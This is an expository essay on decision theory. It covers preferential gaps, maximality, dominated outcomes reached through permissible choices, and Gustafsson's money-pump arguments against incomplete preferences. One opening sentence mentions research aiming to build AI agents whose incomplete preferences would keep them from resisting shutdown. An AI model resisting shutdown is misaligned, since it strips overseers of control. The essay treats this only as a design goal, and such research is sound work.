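# How agents with incomplete preferences can end up with a dominated option through permissible choices

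## Preferential gaps and how they differ from indifference

An agent, such as a person or machine, has incomplete preferences when there is at least one pair of options that it neither ranks nor considers equally good. Someone choosing between a career in law and a career in music, for example, may neither prefer one nor think the two equally good. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, rules this out by assuming that an agent always prefers one of two options or considers them equally good. Economists and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether rationality requires this. A well-known objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent who has them can choose an acceptable option at every step and still end up with something it considers worse than another option it could have had. The objection now matters for AI design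 too, because some researchers hope to build AI agents whose incomplete preferences would keep them from resisting shutdown.

An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it regards X as at least as good as Y. Three other relations are defined in terms of weak preference. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) when it weakly prefers each to the other. It has a *preferential gap* between them (X ∥ Y) when it weakly prefers neither to the other.

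The completeness axiom rules out preferential gaps by requiring that, for all options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) lists it first among the axioms from which he derives expected utility theory. The others are transitivity (if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z) and two conditions on preferences between gambles, independence and continuity. The theory needs completeness because it represents an agent's preferences by giving every option a number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the numbers can't represent a gap between two options.

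### The sweetening test

Indifference and preferential gaps are both symmetrical relations, and both leave the agent without a strict preference. Gustafsson points out that if we took an agent who satisfied expected utility theory and relabelled all its indifferences as gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit. So the distinction matters only if gaps also behave differently from indifference.

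A preferential gap differs from indifference in how it responds when one option gets slightly better or worse. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills. If the first pot gains a bill, the agent will prefer it, and if it loses a bill, the agent will prefer the other. Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. For many people this would be a preferential gap: they would still have no preference if a dollar were added to the egg, although they would certainly take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone.

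A *sweetening* of A, written A+, is A made slightly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise unchanged. A *souring*, A-, is A made slightly worse in the same way. If an agent is indifferent between A and B and strictly prefers A+ to A, then by transitivity it must prefer A+ to B. So an agent that prefers A+ to A but not to B is not indifferent between A and B. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes this kind of attitude as "insensitive to mild sweetening". The sweetening has to be mild because a large enough improvement would give the agent a preference. Adding a million dollars to the egg, for example, would probably settle the choice.

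If any souring of either option, however slight, would close a gap, Gustafsson proposes to treat the case as indifference. Insensitivity to some souring is therefore part of what he means by a gap. He also assumes, more controversially, that a gap which survives some souring of one option also survives some souring of the other.

### Doesn't the agent have to choose?

Some people have long suspected that preferential gaps are an illusion of introspection. On this view, any agent that can choose has a complete ranking, because its choices reveal either a preference or indifference. If an agent offered the egg or the album reliably takes the egg, it prefers the egg. If it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it is indifferent.

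We would expect both an indifferent agent and an agent with a preferential gap to pick arbitrarily between the egg and the album, so an observer needs to see further choices to distinguish them. Suppose the agent chooses among the egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album. An agent with a gap will never take the plain egg, since the egg with a dollar is better, but it may still take the album. An indifferent agent would take the egg with a dollar, because it values the egg and the album equally, so anything better than the egg is also better than the album.

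That pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual consistency condition in economics. Under the axiom, an agent that is willing to take the egg when the album is on offer can't be willing to take the album but not the egg from a larger menu containing both. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) recounts that Eliaz and Ok weakened the axiom in 2006 so that an incomplete preference can account for these choices.

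Human choices are an unreliable basis for a complete ranking of options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews experiments in which people's answers depend on how the question is asked. In one of them, people compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases.

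One could attribute this to bias and say that each person had a complete ranking which one of the two procedures distorted. Cailloux and Destercke's case for incompleteness rests partly on their definition, which counts an attraction as a preference only if it is stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. Still, anyone who infers a complete ranking from such choices has to explain which procedure reveals it correctly. The same review mentions a more direct sign of a gap, suggested by Danan and Ziegelmeyer: willingness to pay a small price to postpone the decision. Someone who is indifferent would ordinarily have no reason to pay.

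### A model with love and money

Suppose an agent judges careers by two things, love and money, and each career has a score for both, written (love, money). The agent has no exact rate of exchange between the two, but allows love any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on money. It weakly prefers one career to another if the first has at least as high a weighted total under every weighting in that range, and strictly prefers it if the first also has a higher total under at least one.

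Let A be a career in accountancy with scores (0, 10), and B a career in music with scores (10, 0). Totals change linearly with the weight, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Career | (love, money) | Total if love counts 0.4 | Total if love counts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | (0, 11) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A- | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |

Accountancy (A) beats music (B) at one end and loses at the other, so the agent has a preferential gap between them. The gap remains if A is improved to A+, which scores 6.6 against 4 at one end and 4.4 against 6 at the other. It also remains if A is worsened to A-. Yet the agent clearly ranks the three accountancy careers, since A+ beats A, and A beats A-, at both ends. The agent would prefer accountancy to music only if accountancy's money score rose to 15, and would prefer music only if that score fell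 to 6⅔.

An agent that always weights love and money equally is indifferent between A and B, which both score 5, and prefers A+, which scores 5.5. Indifference is rare in the model with a range of weightings, because two careers tie on every weighting only if they have the same love score and the same money score.

The model, with its range of weights on love and money, is an example of a more general way to represent incomplete preferences. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok considered preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They proved that, under a technical condition on the prizes, preferences that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness can always be represented by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Roughly, the agent prefers one lottery to another when the first has higher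 expected utility under every function in the set.

### Why gaps have seemed reasonable

The standard philosophical example comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and Raz thought that judgement plainly wrong. Ruth Chang named this form of reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), traces the version about preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published it and credited Howard Raiffa.

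Raz and Chang were writing about what is good rather than what an agent prefers, but the same structure applies to preferences. Chang doesn't conclude that the two careers are incomparable, because she thinks there is a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, whom she considers on a par in creativity. An agent that regards two options as on a par still has a gap between them as defined above, because it regards neither as at least as good as the other.

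Economists also had doubts about completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms are the source of modern expected utility theory, conceded that allowing for gaps "may even in a way be more realistic". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without the assumption. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and thought it a poor description of real life and hard to accept even as an ideal. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) quotes both remarks and adds a medical case in which one treatment offers twenty more years at 70 percent quality of life and another offers fifteen years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient who refuses to decide by that calculation doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

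The main rival view is that these examples involve vagueness rather than gaps. Just as there is no fact of the matter about whether some men are bald, there may be none about whether some options are at least as good as others. On this view, the agent's preferences are complete but *indeterminate*. One of the ordinary relations holds between law and music, but it is unsettled which. In the love-and-money model, each weighting from 0.4 to 0.6 would then be one acceptable way of making a vague preference precise. Accountancy ranks higher on weightings below 0.5, music ranks higher on those above, and they tie at 0.5, so every weighting yields some ranking.

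The sweetening test can't decide between the two readings, because the ranking of A+ and B also changes with the weighting. John Broome argues for vagueness, but his argument relies on a principle about comparatives, and Andersson and Hsieh report that other philosophers have found many counterexamples to it. Others favour the vagueness reading because everybody already accepts that some words are vague, while gaps would be an additional assumption.

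Which reading is correct matters for *money pumps*, series of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. He thinks it succeeds if rationality permits indeterminate preferences but requires complete ones. So a defender of expected utility theory needs a separate argument that gaps are irrational.

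### Permissible options, plans and decision trees

An agent with gaps cannot always follow the most familiar rule for choosing, which is to pick an option at least as good as every alternative. If it has a gap between A and B and must choose between them, neither qualifies. The economist Amartya Sen contrasted this rule with a weaker one, usually called *maximality*, under which an option is *permissible* as long as the agent does not strictly prefer any other available option to it. Both A and B are permissible under this rule. Despite the name, the agent need not be maximising any quantity. Chang objects that nothing would justify a choice between truly incomparable options. But an agent with gaps must still choose, and maximality at least keeps it from taking an option when it prefers another that is available.

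Whether an option is permissible depends on which other options are available. If the agent is offered A, A- and B, it may take A or B but not A-, because it prefers A to A-. If it is offered only A- and B, it may take either.

Decision theorists represent a sequence of choices as a decision tree, read from left to right. Squares mark points where the agent chooses, circles mark points where chance determines what happens, and each branch ends in an outcome. For example, a music student must decide in spring whether to sign with an accountancy firm, which leads to A at (0, 10). If the student declines, they choose in autumn between an orchestra, B at (10, 0), and a slightly less satisfying one, B- at (9, 0). This tree has two squares and three outcomes.

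A *plan* specifies what to choose at every choice point that one can reach by following it. The student has three plans: sign; decline and join the better orchestra; decline and join the worse one. The first plan needs no instruction for autumn, because a student who signs never faces the autumn choice. If the tree also had a circle, such as a coin toss over whether the better orchestra keeps its funding, a plan could lead to a lottery over outcomes, and the student would compare plans by comparing lotteries.

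An outcome is a *dominated option* if the agent strictly disprefers it to another outcome that some available plan would have secured. B- is dominated here because the student could have secured B, which is better on every weighting, by declining and then joining the better orchestra. Maximality rules out B- in autumn because B is still on offer. But permissibility depends only on what is on offer at the time. If the better outcome had been on the branch the student turned down in spring, maximality would have permitted B- in autumn. B- would still have been dominated, because domination depends on every plan that was available at the start.

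## How two permissible choices lead to a dominated option

Suppose the accountancy firm that the music student considers in spring also recruits in autumn, but pays its late recruits slightly less. In spring the student can either sign and get A, the accountancy career at (0, 10), or decline. If the student declines, they choose in autumn between B, the orchestra at (10, 0), and A-, the lower-paid accountancy job at (0, 9). The student knows all of this from the start.

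In the *single-souring case*, the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and A-. It has a preferential gap between B and A, and also between B and A-.

In spring the student considers accountancy and music and prefers neither to the other, so maximality permits declining the job to pursue music. By autumn accountancy is available only at the lower salary. The student again has no preference between accountancy and music, so maximality also permits choosing A-. A student who declines in spring and joins the firm in autumn therefore ends up with a dominated option, because signing in spring would have secured A, the same career at a higher salary. Yet the student never chose an option while preferring another that was still available. *Piecemeal choice* means taking any permissible option at each step and judging it only against the options then available.

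On the love-and-money scores, turning down accountancy for music makes sense if love has a weight of at least 0.5. Going back to accountancy at the lower salary makes sense only if love has a weight below about 0.47. Some weights in the range from 0.4 to 0.6 support the first choice and others support the second, but none supports both, and every weight puts the final result below A. *Money-Pump Arguments* reports a similar example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One ranking puts B first, then A, then A-. The other puts A first, then A-, then B. The first ranking supports moving from A to B, and the second supports moving from B to A-, but both put A above A-.

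Maximality doesn't determine which permissible option to take. If the student decides by tossing a fair coin each time, the probability is 1/2 that they sign in spring, 1/4 that they join the orchestra, and 1/4 that they end up with A-. More generally, an agent that moves on with probability *p* and then takes A- with probability *q* ends up with A- with probability *pq*.

An agent can end up with a dominated option even if nobody is trying to profit from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Broome assumes that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that the two aren't equally good. It is therefore permissible for Abraham to set out. At the foot of the mountain, it is also permissible for him to turn back,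 since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying. But turning back is definitely worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Refusing to set out is A, the sacrifice is B, and turning back is A-.

Looking ahead doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. Suppose the student realises in spring that the autumn choice will come down to a coin toss. Declining is then a gamble with an even chance of B or A-. If love counts 0.4, the gamble's expected total is 4.7, compared with 6 for signing. If love counts 0.6, it is 4.8, compared with 4. Neither option does better across the whole range, so the student still has a gap between them and may still decline. Gustafsson thinks the agent should keep A anyway, but his reasons depend on which of the two choices is at fault.

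### Settling too early

Now suppose the firm struggles to find recruits every autumn and pays late ones slightly more. The student can still sign for A in spring, or decline and choose in autumn between the orchestra and A+, the accountancy career at (0, 11). This is the *single-sweetening case*, in which the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and A+, and has a gap between B and both A and A+.

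A student who chooses piecemeal sees the spring decision as a choice between accountancy and music, and may sign because neither seems better. Signing leads to A, but declining and then joining the firm would have led to A+, the same career on a higher salary. If the student flips a fair coin at each step, they end up with A half the time, and with B and A+ a quarter of the time each. The dominated outcome is twice as likely as in the single-souring case because it takes only one choice to reach it.

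Looking ahead helps here, provided the student compares whole plans. Declining and then taking A+ is better than signing on every weighting, so a student who considers all three plans in spring won't sign. Either option is then permissible in autumn, since the student has a preferential gap between B and A+. If late recruits earn less, comparing whole plans also rules out declining and then taking A-. But if a student who has already declined judges the autumn choice on its own, A- is permissible again.

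Predicting only a coin toss in autumn helps the student less. An even chance of B or A+ has expected totals of 5.3 and 5.2, compared with 6 and 4 for A. The student has a preferential gap between that gamble and A, so signing is still permissible.

In both cases it matters that the student knows the autumn salary in advance. If the firm announced it only after the spring deadline, a student who signed and missed the higher salary would have been unlucky, and we could infer little about the student's preferences from the loss. Gustafsson therefore holds that a money-pump argument is compelling only if the agent knows the whole series of choices in advance.

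### Chang's tea and coffee

The single-souring case comes from Ruth Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurable values. Chang imagines that she is about to drink a cup of hot, freshly brewed tea when someone offers her a cup of coffee in exchange. The tea and the coffee are incomparable in taste, so the views she is criticising can justify the swap. Before she can drink the coffee, the same person offers to exchange it for a cup of tea that is slightly less hot and fresh than the first. This tea is also incomparable with the coffee, so the same views can justify a second swap. She ends up with warm tea that, by her own standards, is definitely less tasty than the hot tea she started with.

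Chang used the example to support her view that nothing justifies a choice between incomparable options, not to argue that rational people must have complete preferences. If practical reason could justify such choices, she argued, it could also justify a series of swaps like the one with the tea. Repeated across many kinds of goods, such swaps would leave people with "lives barely worth living". She called these people "merit pumps" and challenged her opponents to explain, without inventing a rule for the purpose, how reason stops people from becoming them.

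Chang considered this less serious than her theoretical objection that any reason for a choice gets its force from a comparison. She also conceded in a note that some of her opponents might have an answer. Elijah Millgram, for example, ties the justification of a choice to the agent's past choices, so having already given up hot tea could count against accepting warm tea.

Gustafsson turned the example into an argument about preferences. In his version, A is an apple, B is an orange and A- is the apple with some small loss attached. He begins with the second choice, between the orange and the worsened apple, and finds neither option irrational. He then considers the first choice by *backward induction*, which means predicting one's later choice and taking it into account now. Since the agent might later take either option, backward induction can't rule out either one, and it is unclear how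 the agent should allow for this when deciding whether to give up the apple. The agent doesn't prefer the apple to the orange, so giving up the apple may not seem irrational either.

Gustafsson thinks that when an agent has a gap between two options, choosing either is neither positively permitted nor irrational. He adds that this argument needs only the claim that neither choice is irrational. Maximality's permissible options are permissible in the weaker sense that choosing them is not irrational.

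### A longer drift

Chang's remark about lives barely worth living suggests that the loss can continue beyond two swaps. We can check this with the love-and-money model. Suppose someone keeps moving between accountancy and music, and loses a little seniority each time they return to a profession. They start in accountancy at (0, 10), move to music at (10, 0), go back to accountancy at (0, 9), then to music at (9, 0), and so on.

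One of these careers offers only money and the other only love. In the model, the agent has a gap between two such careers whenever the lower score is more than two thirds of the higher one. For example, (0, *m*) beats (*l*, 0) when love counts 0.4 if 0.6*m* is greater than 0.4*l*, which means that *m* is more than two thirds of *l*. The same calculation at the other end of the range gives the same limit for *l*. Here are the first few moves and the last few:

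| Current career | Next offer | Totals if love counts 0.4 | Totals if love counts 0.6 | Agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (10, 0) | 6 against 4 | 4 against 6 | gap |
| (10, 0) | (0, 9) | 4 against 5.4 | 6 against 3.6 | gap |
| (0, 9) | (9, 0) | 5.4 against 3.6 | 3.6 against 5.4 | gap |
| … | … | … | … | gap |
| (4, 0) | (0, 3) | 1.6 against 1.8 | 2.4 against 1.2 | gap |
| (0, 3) | (3, 0) | 1.8 against 1.2 | 1.2 against 1.8 | gap |
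| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 1.2 against 1.2 | 1.8 against 0.8 | refuses |

After fourteen moves, the agent is in accountancy at (0, 3). It has lost 70% of its original money score and gained nothing in love. It may still move to music at (3, 0), but from there it would refuse (0, 2), which ties with music when love has a weight of 0.4 and does worse on every other weighting.

At first, the agent can't always detect its loss by comparing its current career with its original one. When it is in music at (9, 0), (8, 0) or (7, 0), it has no preference between that career and the accountancy career it started with. From (0, 6) onwards, every career it holds is strictly worse than both (0, 10) and (10, 0).

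The likelihood of such a long decline depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at each offer. If the first refusal ends the series, the chance of going all the way to (0, 3) is 1 in 16,384. If the same offer is repeated after each refusal, the agent eventually gets there, after 28 offers on average. An agent that happens to accept every permissible move gets there in 14.

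The agent can lose more in total when each step is smaller. If each return to a profession lowers the score by a fixed amount *s*, an agent in music at (*x*, 0) may accept accountancy at (0, *x* − *s*) as long as *x* is more than 3*s*. With steps of 0.1 rather than 1, the agent can fall to (0.3, 0) before refusing the next offer. If each return instead lowers the score by a tenth of its current value, the agent never has to refuse, because nine tenths is more than two thirds. After 22 returns to accountancy, less than a tenth of the original score is left.

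The agent can lose much less if only one career gets worse. Suppose music stays at (10, 0) while each return to accountancy pays less than the one before. The agent may leave music for accountancy at (0, 9), later at (0, 8) and later still at (0, 7), but it will refuse (0, 6). However small the steps are, it will never give up music at (10, 0) for a money score of 6⅔ or less, so it can lose no more than a third of its original money score. It will accept a score that low only if music gets worse too.

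Chang's bleak conclusion therefore requires more than a few gaps in the agent's preferences. Both kinds of option have to get worse, and the gaps between them must persist as they do. The gaps must also be wide enough. If the weight on love ranged only from 0.45 to 0.55, the agent moving in steps of 1 would stop at (5, 0), because it would prefer that to (0, 4).

### Forcing and non-forcing money pumps

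An agent with preference gaps could refuse every move in this decline without going against any of its preferences, but an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, could not.

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story, set in 1955, about an academic choosing between three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic holds A but prefers C because it pays a lot more. They also prefer B to C, and A to B, because each offers more prestige for only slightly less salary. The dean charges $20 for each swap, and the academic strictly prefers each new contract, even after paying the fee, to the one they give up. After swapping A for C, C for B, and B for A, the academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

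An academic who foresaw the whole series of offers could avoid the loss. They would see that accepting B would lead to paying for A again, so they would stop at C, which they prefer to A with less money. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The agent starts with A and can first pay a small fee to keep it and end the offers, which amounts to choosing A-. If it refuses, it can swap A for B. If it also refuses that, it can swap A for C or keep A for free.

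We can work backwards from the last choice, where the agent would take C because it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it would take B at the second choice, because it prefers B to C. At the first choice it is therefore effectively choosing between A- and B. If the fee is small enough, it prefers A- to B, just as it prefers A to B. So the agent pays a fee to keep A, which it could have kept for free, even though it knew about every offer in advance.

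This money pump is *forcing*, because the agent's preferences require each losing step. A money pump is *non-forcing* if the preferences allow some step without requiring it. Gustafsson and Espinoza drew this distinction in 2010. The single-souring case and the long drift between accountancy and music are both non-forcing. Gustafsson argues that a different series of offers can also force an agent with incomplete preferences into a loss, but only given further assumptions about how the agent should choose. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, accepts that incomplete preferences leave an agent vulnerable to money pumps, but considers the money-pump argument for transitivity more serious than the one for completeness.

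A non-forcing money pump is an unreliable way to make money. Suppose an exploiter has an orange and the agent has an apple. The exploiter offers the orange for the apple, and then offers to swap back if the agent pays ten cents. If the agent accepts both offers, the exploiter gets the orange back and gains ten cents. But the agent may accept the first offer and refuse the second. The exploiter has then only exchanged an orange for an apple, which might be bad for the exploiter and needn't be bad for the agent.

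If the agent decides by tossing a coin, nothing happens half the time. The exploiter earns ten cents a quarter of the time and is left with the apple the other quarter. An exploiter who values the orange at over ten cents more than the apple will therefore lose on average by making these offers. The dean does not face this risk if the academic judges each swap on its own, because the academic will then pay $20 every time.

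An agent that ends up with A- has something worse than it could have had, and its loss is the same whether or not anyone else gains.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. *Opportunism* is the stricter requirement that the agent never accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain. Nothing compels the student choosing between accountancy and music to do either, but if they choose piecemeal, they may accept a sure loss when the firm pays late recruits less, or forgo a sure gain when it pays them more.

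## Which choice is at fault, and when the loss becomes compulsory

When a student turns down the accountancy job in spring and joins the firm on a lower salary in autumn, maximality permits both choices. If the student made a mistake, it isn't obvious which choice it was. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that the mistake was declining the job in spring, and that this would have been a mistake even if the student had later joined the orchestra. From this he derives a rule of caution for agents with preferential gaps. He then describes a series of offers in which that rule requires the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. If he is right, such agents are sometimes required to take a loss, not merely permitted to.

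### Two principles about losses

Gustafsson's main assumption is the *Principle of Unexploitability*, which applies to an agent that knows in advance every choice it may face. Suppose only one available plan amounts to refusing all of an exploiter's offers, and it leaves the agent with X. Another available plan leaves the agent with X-, a souring of X that it likes less. Under the principle, a rational agent won't follow the plan that leads to X-.

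This doesn't quite fit the student, because the firm isn't exploiting anyone. Gustafsson assumes a second principle, the *Irrationality of Single Sourings*, for which he cites John Broome. Under this principle, if an agent prefers X to X-, can either take X at once or move on to a choice between X- and Y, and knows what choices lie ahead, then moving on and taking X- is an irrational sequence. The principle applies whether or not anyone profits, and regardless of what the agent would have had by refusing every offer.

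To see how the principles differ, suppose the student already has a place in the orchestra. The firm offers A in spring, which the student refuses, and A- in autumn, which the student accepts. These choices don't violate the Principle of Unexploitability, because the student has swapped the orchestra for a job they consider neither better nor worse, and so hasn't paid for something they already had. The choices do violate the Irrationality of Single Sourings, because the student could have had A.

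### Why the mistake has to come first

An irrational sequence of choices does not obviously contain an irrational choice. Gustafsson links the two with the *Principle of Rational Decomposition*: if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational. He defends the principle on the ground that people can act only at particular moments. If the student did nothing irrational at any moment, a ban on the whole sequence could never have steered them away from completing it. If the ban instead takes effect in autumn, when the student is about to complete the sequence, then taking A- in autumn is an irrational choice and the principle still holds.

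The condition about preferences matters because, if preferential gaps are themselves irrational, the student is irrational for as long as they have one, and we needn't look for a faulty choice. Gustafsson eventually wants to show that such gaps are irrational, so he can't assume it here.

Gustafsson's argument that the autumn choice is not at fault relies on *separability*, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it. By autumn, A is no longer available, and the student has no preference between B and A-. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson stresses that even a student who remembers turning down A has no reason, in autumn, to rule out A-.

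The student might look for a reason to take B by assuming that their past choices were rational. Declining A would have been irrational if they were going to end up with A-, so they must have been going to take B. Gustafsson finds this implausible because he sees no reason for the student to care in autumn whether the spring choice was rational, since the chance to have A is already gone. He also asks which choice the student should regret. Choosing differently in autumn would have given them B, which they don't prefer to A-, while choosing differently in spring would have given them A, which they do prefer.

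So far, the argument shows only that declining is irrational if the student later takes A-. Declining may be rational if they join the orchestra instead. Gustafsson held this view in 2016, but he now rejects it because it makes a choice's rationality depend on what happens later. According to his *Principle of Future-Choice Independence*, whether a choice is rational, and whether the agent's beliefs and preferences at the time are rational, can't depend on what the agent in fact chooses later. It may still depend on what the agent expects to choose, so the principle is compatible with backward induction.

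On these premises, a student who declines in spring and joins the orchestra in autumn has supposedly done nothing irrational.

1. Imagine that this student had taken A- in autumn instead. Their beliefs and preferences up to then would have been the same, so by Future-Choice Independence these would still not be irrational.
2. Declining and then taking A- would have been an irrational sequence, by the Irrationality of Single Sourings.
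3. At least one of the two choices would therefore have been irrational, by Rational Decomposition.
4. It wouldn't have been the autumn choice, by separability. So it would have been the decision to decline.
5. By Future-Choice Independence again, declining was also irrational in the actual case, where the student joined the orchestra.

### The rule of precaution

The rule that follows is called *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*. It applies when an agent can take X now or move on to a choice between X- and Y. The agent must take X if it prefers X to X-, doesn't prefer Y to X-, and knows what choices it faces. The student must therefore sign in spring.

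Gustafsson also proposes a broader rule, *precautionary backward induction*, which forbids taking a risk that has a downside and no upside. He considers the argument for it slightly less conclusive. For each option, the agent lists every outcome it could still reach without making an irrational choice later. Choosing option A over option B is irrational if some outcome on A's list is worse than some outcome on B's, and no outcome on B's list is worse than any on A's.

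The broader rule deals with both of the two-step cases:

| Case | Keeping A leads to | Moving on could lead to | Comparison | The agent must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A | B or A- | A- is worse than A, and A is worse than neither | keep A |
| Single-sweetening | A | B or A+ | A is worse than A+, and neither is worse than A | move on |

Minimal Unidimensional Precaution does not apply to the single-sweetening case, because moving on can't lead to a worse version of A. The broader rule does apply, and an agent that follows it will end up with B or A+, neither of which is dominated.

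Both rules can fail in more complicated trees. Suppose the student must choose between two summer programmes. A music course leads to a choice between B and A-, and an internship leads to a choice between A and B-, the less satisfying orchestra. Each programme could lead to something worse than an outcome of the other, so precaution favours neither. The student may take the course and end up with A- when the internship could have led to A, or take the internship and end up with B- when the course could have led to B. If the student tosses a fair coin at each point, they end up with a dominated option half the time.

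Gustafsson calls this arrangement the Dual-Souring Money Pump. It is as unreliable for an exploiter as the single-souring case. Making the loss compulsory requires a different decision tree.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Suppose an accountant already has A, the job at (0, 10), and a recruiter will make up to four offers in a fixed order. The accountant knows the whole series. Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves the accountant with A.

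| Offer | If the accountant accepts | If the accountant refuses | Under precaution, the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up one point of salary to end the offers | A- (0, 9) | Next offer | must accept |
| Give up two points of salary to end the offers | A-- (0, 8) | Next offer | may do either |
| Move to the better orchestra | B (10, 0) | Next offer | must accept |
| Move to the less satisfying orchestra | B- (9, 0) | Keeps A (0, 10) | may do either |

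The last column comes from working backwards from the final offer, where the accountant chooses between A and B-. If love has a weight of 0.4, A scores 6 and B- scores 3.6, but if love has a weight of 0.6, A scores 4 and B- scores 5.4. The accountant therefore has a preferential gap between them and may choose either.

One step earlier, the accountant can accept B. Refusing could lead to B-, which is worse than B, or to A, which is not better than B, so the accountant must accept B.

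When offered the chance to give up two points, the accountant predicts that they would accept B after refusing, so they are in effect choosing between A-- and B. They have a preferential gap between these too, so either choice is allowed. At one end of the range A-- totals 4.8 and B totals 4, and at the other A-- totals 3.2 and B totals 6.

At the start, accepting gives the accountant A-. Refusing could lead to A--, which is worse, or to B, which is not better than A-. Precaution therefore requires the accountant to accept, which means giving up a point of salary to keep a job they could have kept on full pay by refusing everything.

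Unlike the exploiter, who might get stuck with an unwanted apple, the recruiter doesn't risk having to give anything up if the accountant is rational in this sense. The fee can also be larger. For the argument to work in the love-and-money model, the second fee has to leave the accountant with a salary above 6⅔, because otherwise they would prefer music to paying it. The first fee only has to be a little smaller than the second. The recruiter could ask for 3 points and then 3.2, and precaution would require the accountant to give up 3 of their original 10. Gustafsson adds that if the gaps survive small differences in money throughout, one can combine many such series so that the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid them all.

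Working backwards in this way requires the accountant to predict what they would do after refusing the first offer. But refusing is supposed to be irrational, so why should they trust themselves to be rational afterwards? Gustafsson answers by assuming only that agents stay rational, and trust themselves to do so, at points they can reach without an irrational choice.

Suppose the accountant could reach all four offers without choosing irrationally. Then the reasoning about B and B- applies and refusing B is irrational, so they couldn't rationally reach the fourth offer, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that they could reach only the first three. They would then accept B if they got that far, but they might accept A-- before that, so it would be irrational to refuse A- at the start, which is again a contradiction. Finally, if they could reach only the first two, they would have to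 accept A-- at the second. Since they prefer A-, refusing it at the start would again be irrational. The accountant must therefore accept A- at the first offer to avoid choosing irrationally.

The accountant can't both follow precaution and satisfy the Principle of Unexploitability. Gustafsson concludes that the preferences are at fault. He relies on the *Principle of Preferential Invulnerability*, according to which preferences are irrational in all situations if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. His reason is that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. On this principle, the accountant's preferences are irrational even if real recruiters never make offers like these.

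*There are no coherence theorems* points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. Gustafsson lists ten for this argument. Separability, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence together imply precaution. The agent's predictions come from backward induction, limited to points that the agent can reach without an irrational choice. Unexploitability and Preferential Invulnerability connect the loss to the preferences. He also assumes that the series of offers is possible, that gaps survive some souring on one side, and that they then survive some souring on the other side too. If we accept precaution directly, we don't need the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition or Future-Choice Independence.

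### Can a sequence be irrational when no step is?

Rational Decomposition is compatible with the fact that two medicines can be safe separately but dangerous together. Someone who takes one after the other makes the mistake when they take the second, because the first is already in their system. Gustafsson similarly argues that standard examples of two acceptable acts with an unacceptable combination involve choosing both at once, and don't carry over to choices made one after another.

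Rabinowicz gives a better example, an agent who is undecided between two complete rankings, each of which supports one of the two moves. He concludes that neither move is irrational but the sequence is. Gustafsson objects that this agent judges each choice without looking ahead. Rabinowicz then suggests an agent who does look ahead but is wrongly confident that they will stay with B. Gustafsson replies that the irrationality of the sequence still never guides this agent away from completing it.

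How convincing this is depends on what requirements of rationality are for. A ban on the sequence could give the student some guidance in spring, when they compare whole plans and discard the one that ends in A-. If separability holds, though, the ban can't make it irrational to depart from the remaining plan in autumn. One could still use the ban to judge what people have done over time, without expecting it to guide each choice. But then a person could act irrationally over a year without doing, believing or preferring anything irrational on any day of it. That is odd, and Rational Decomposition seems to be one of the safer premises.

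### An agent that knows what it will do

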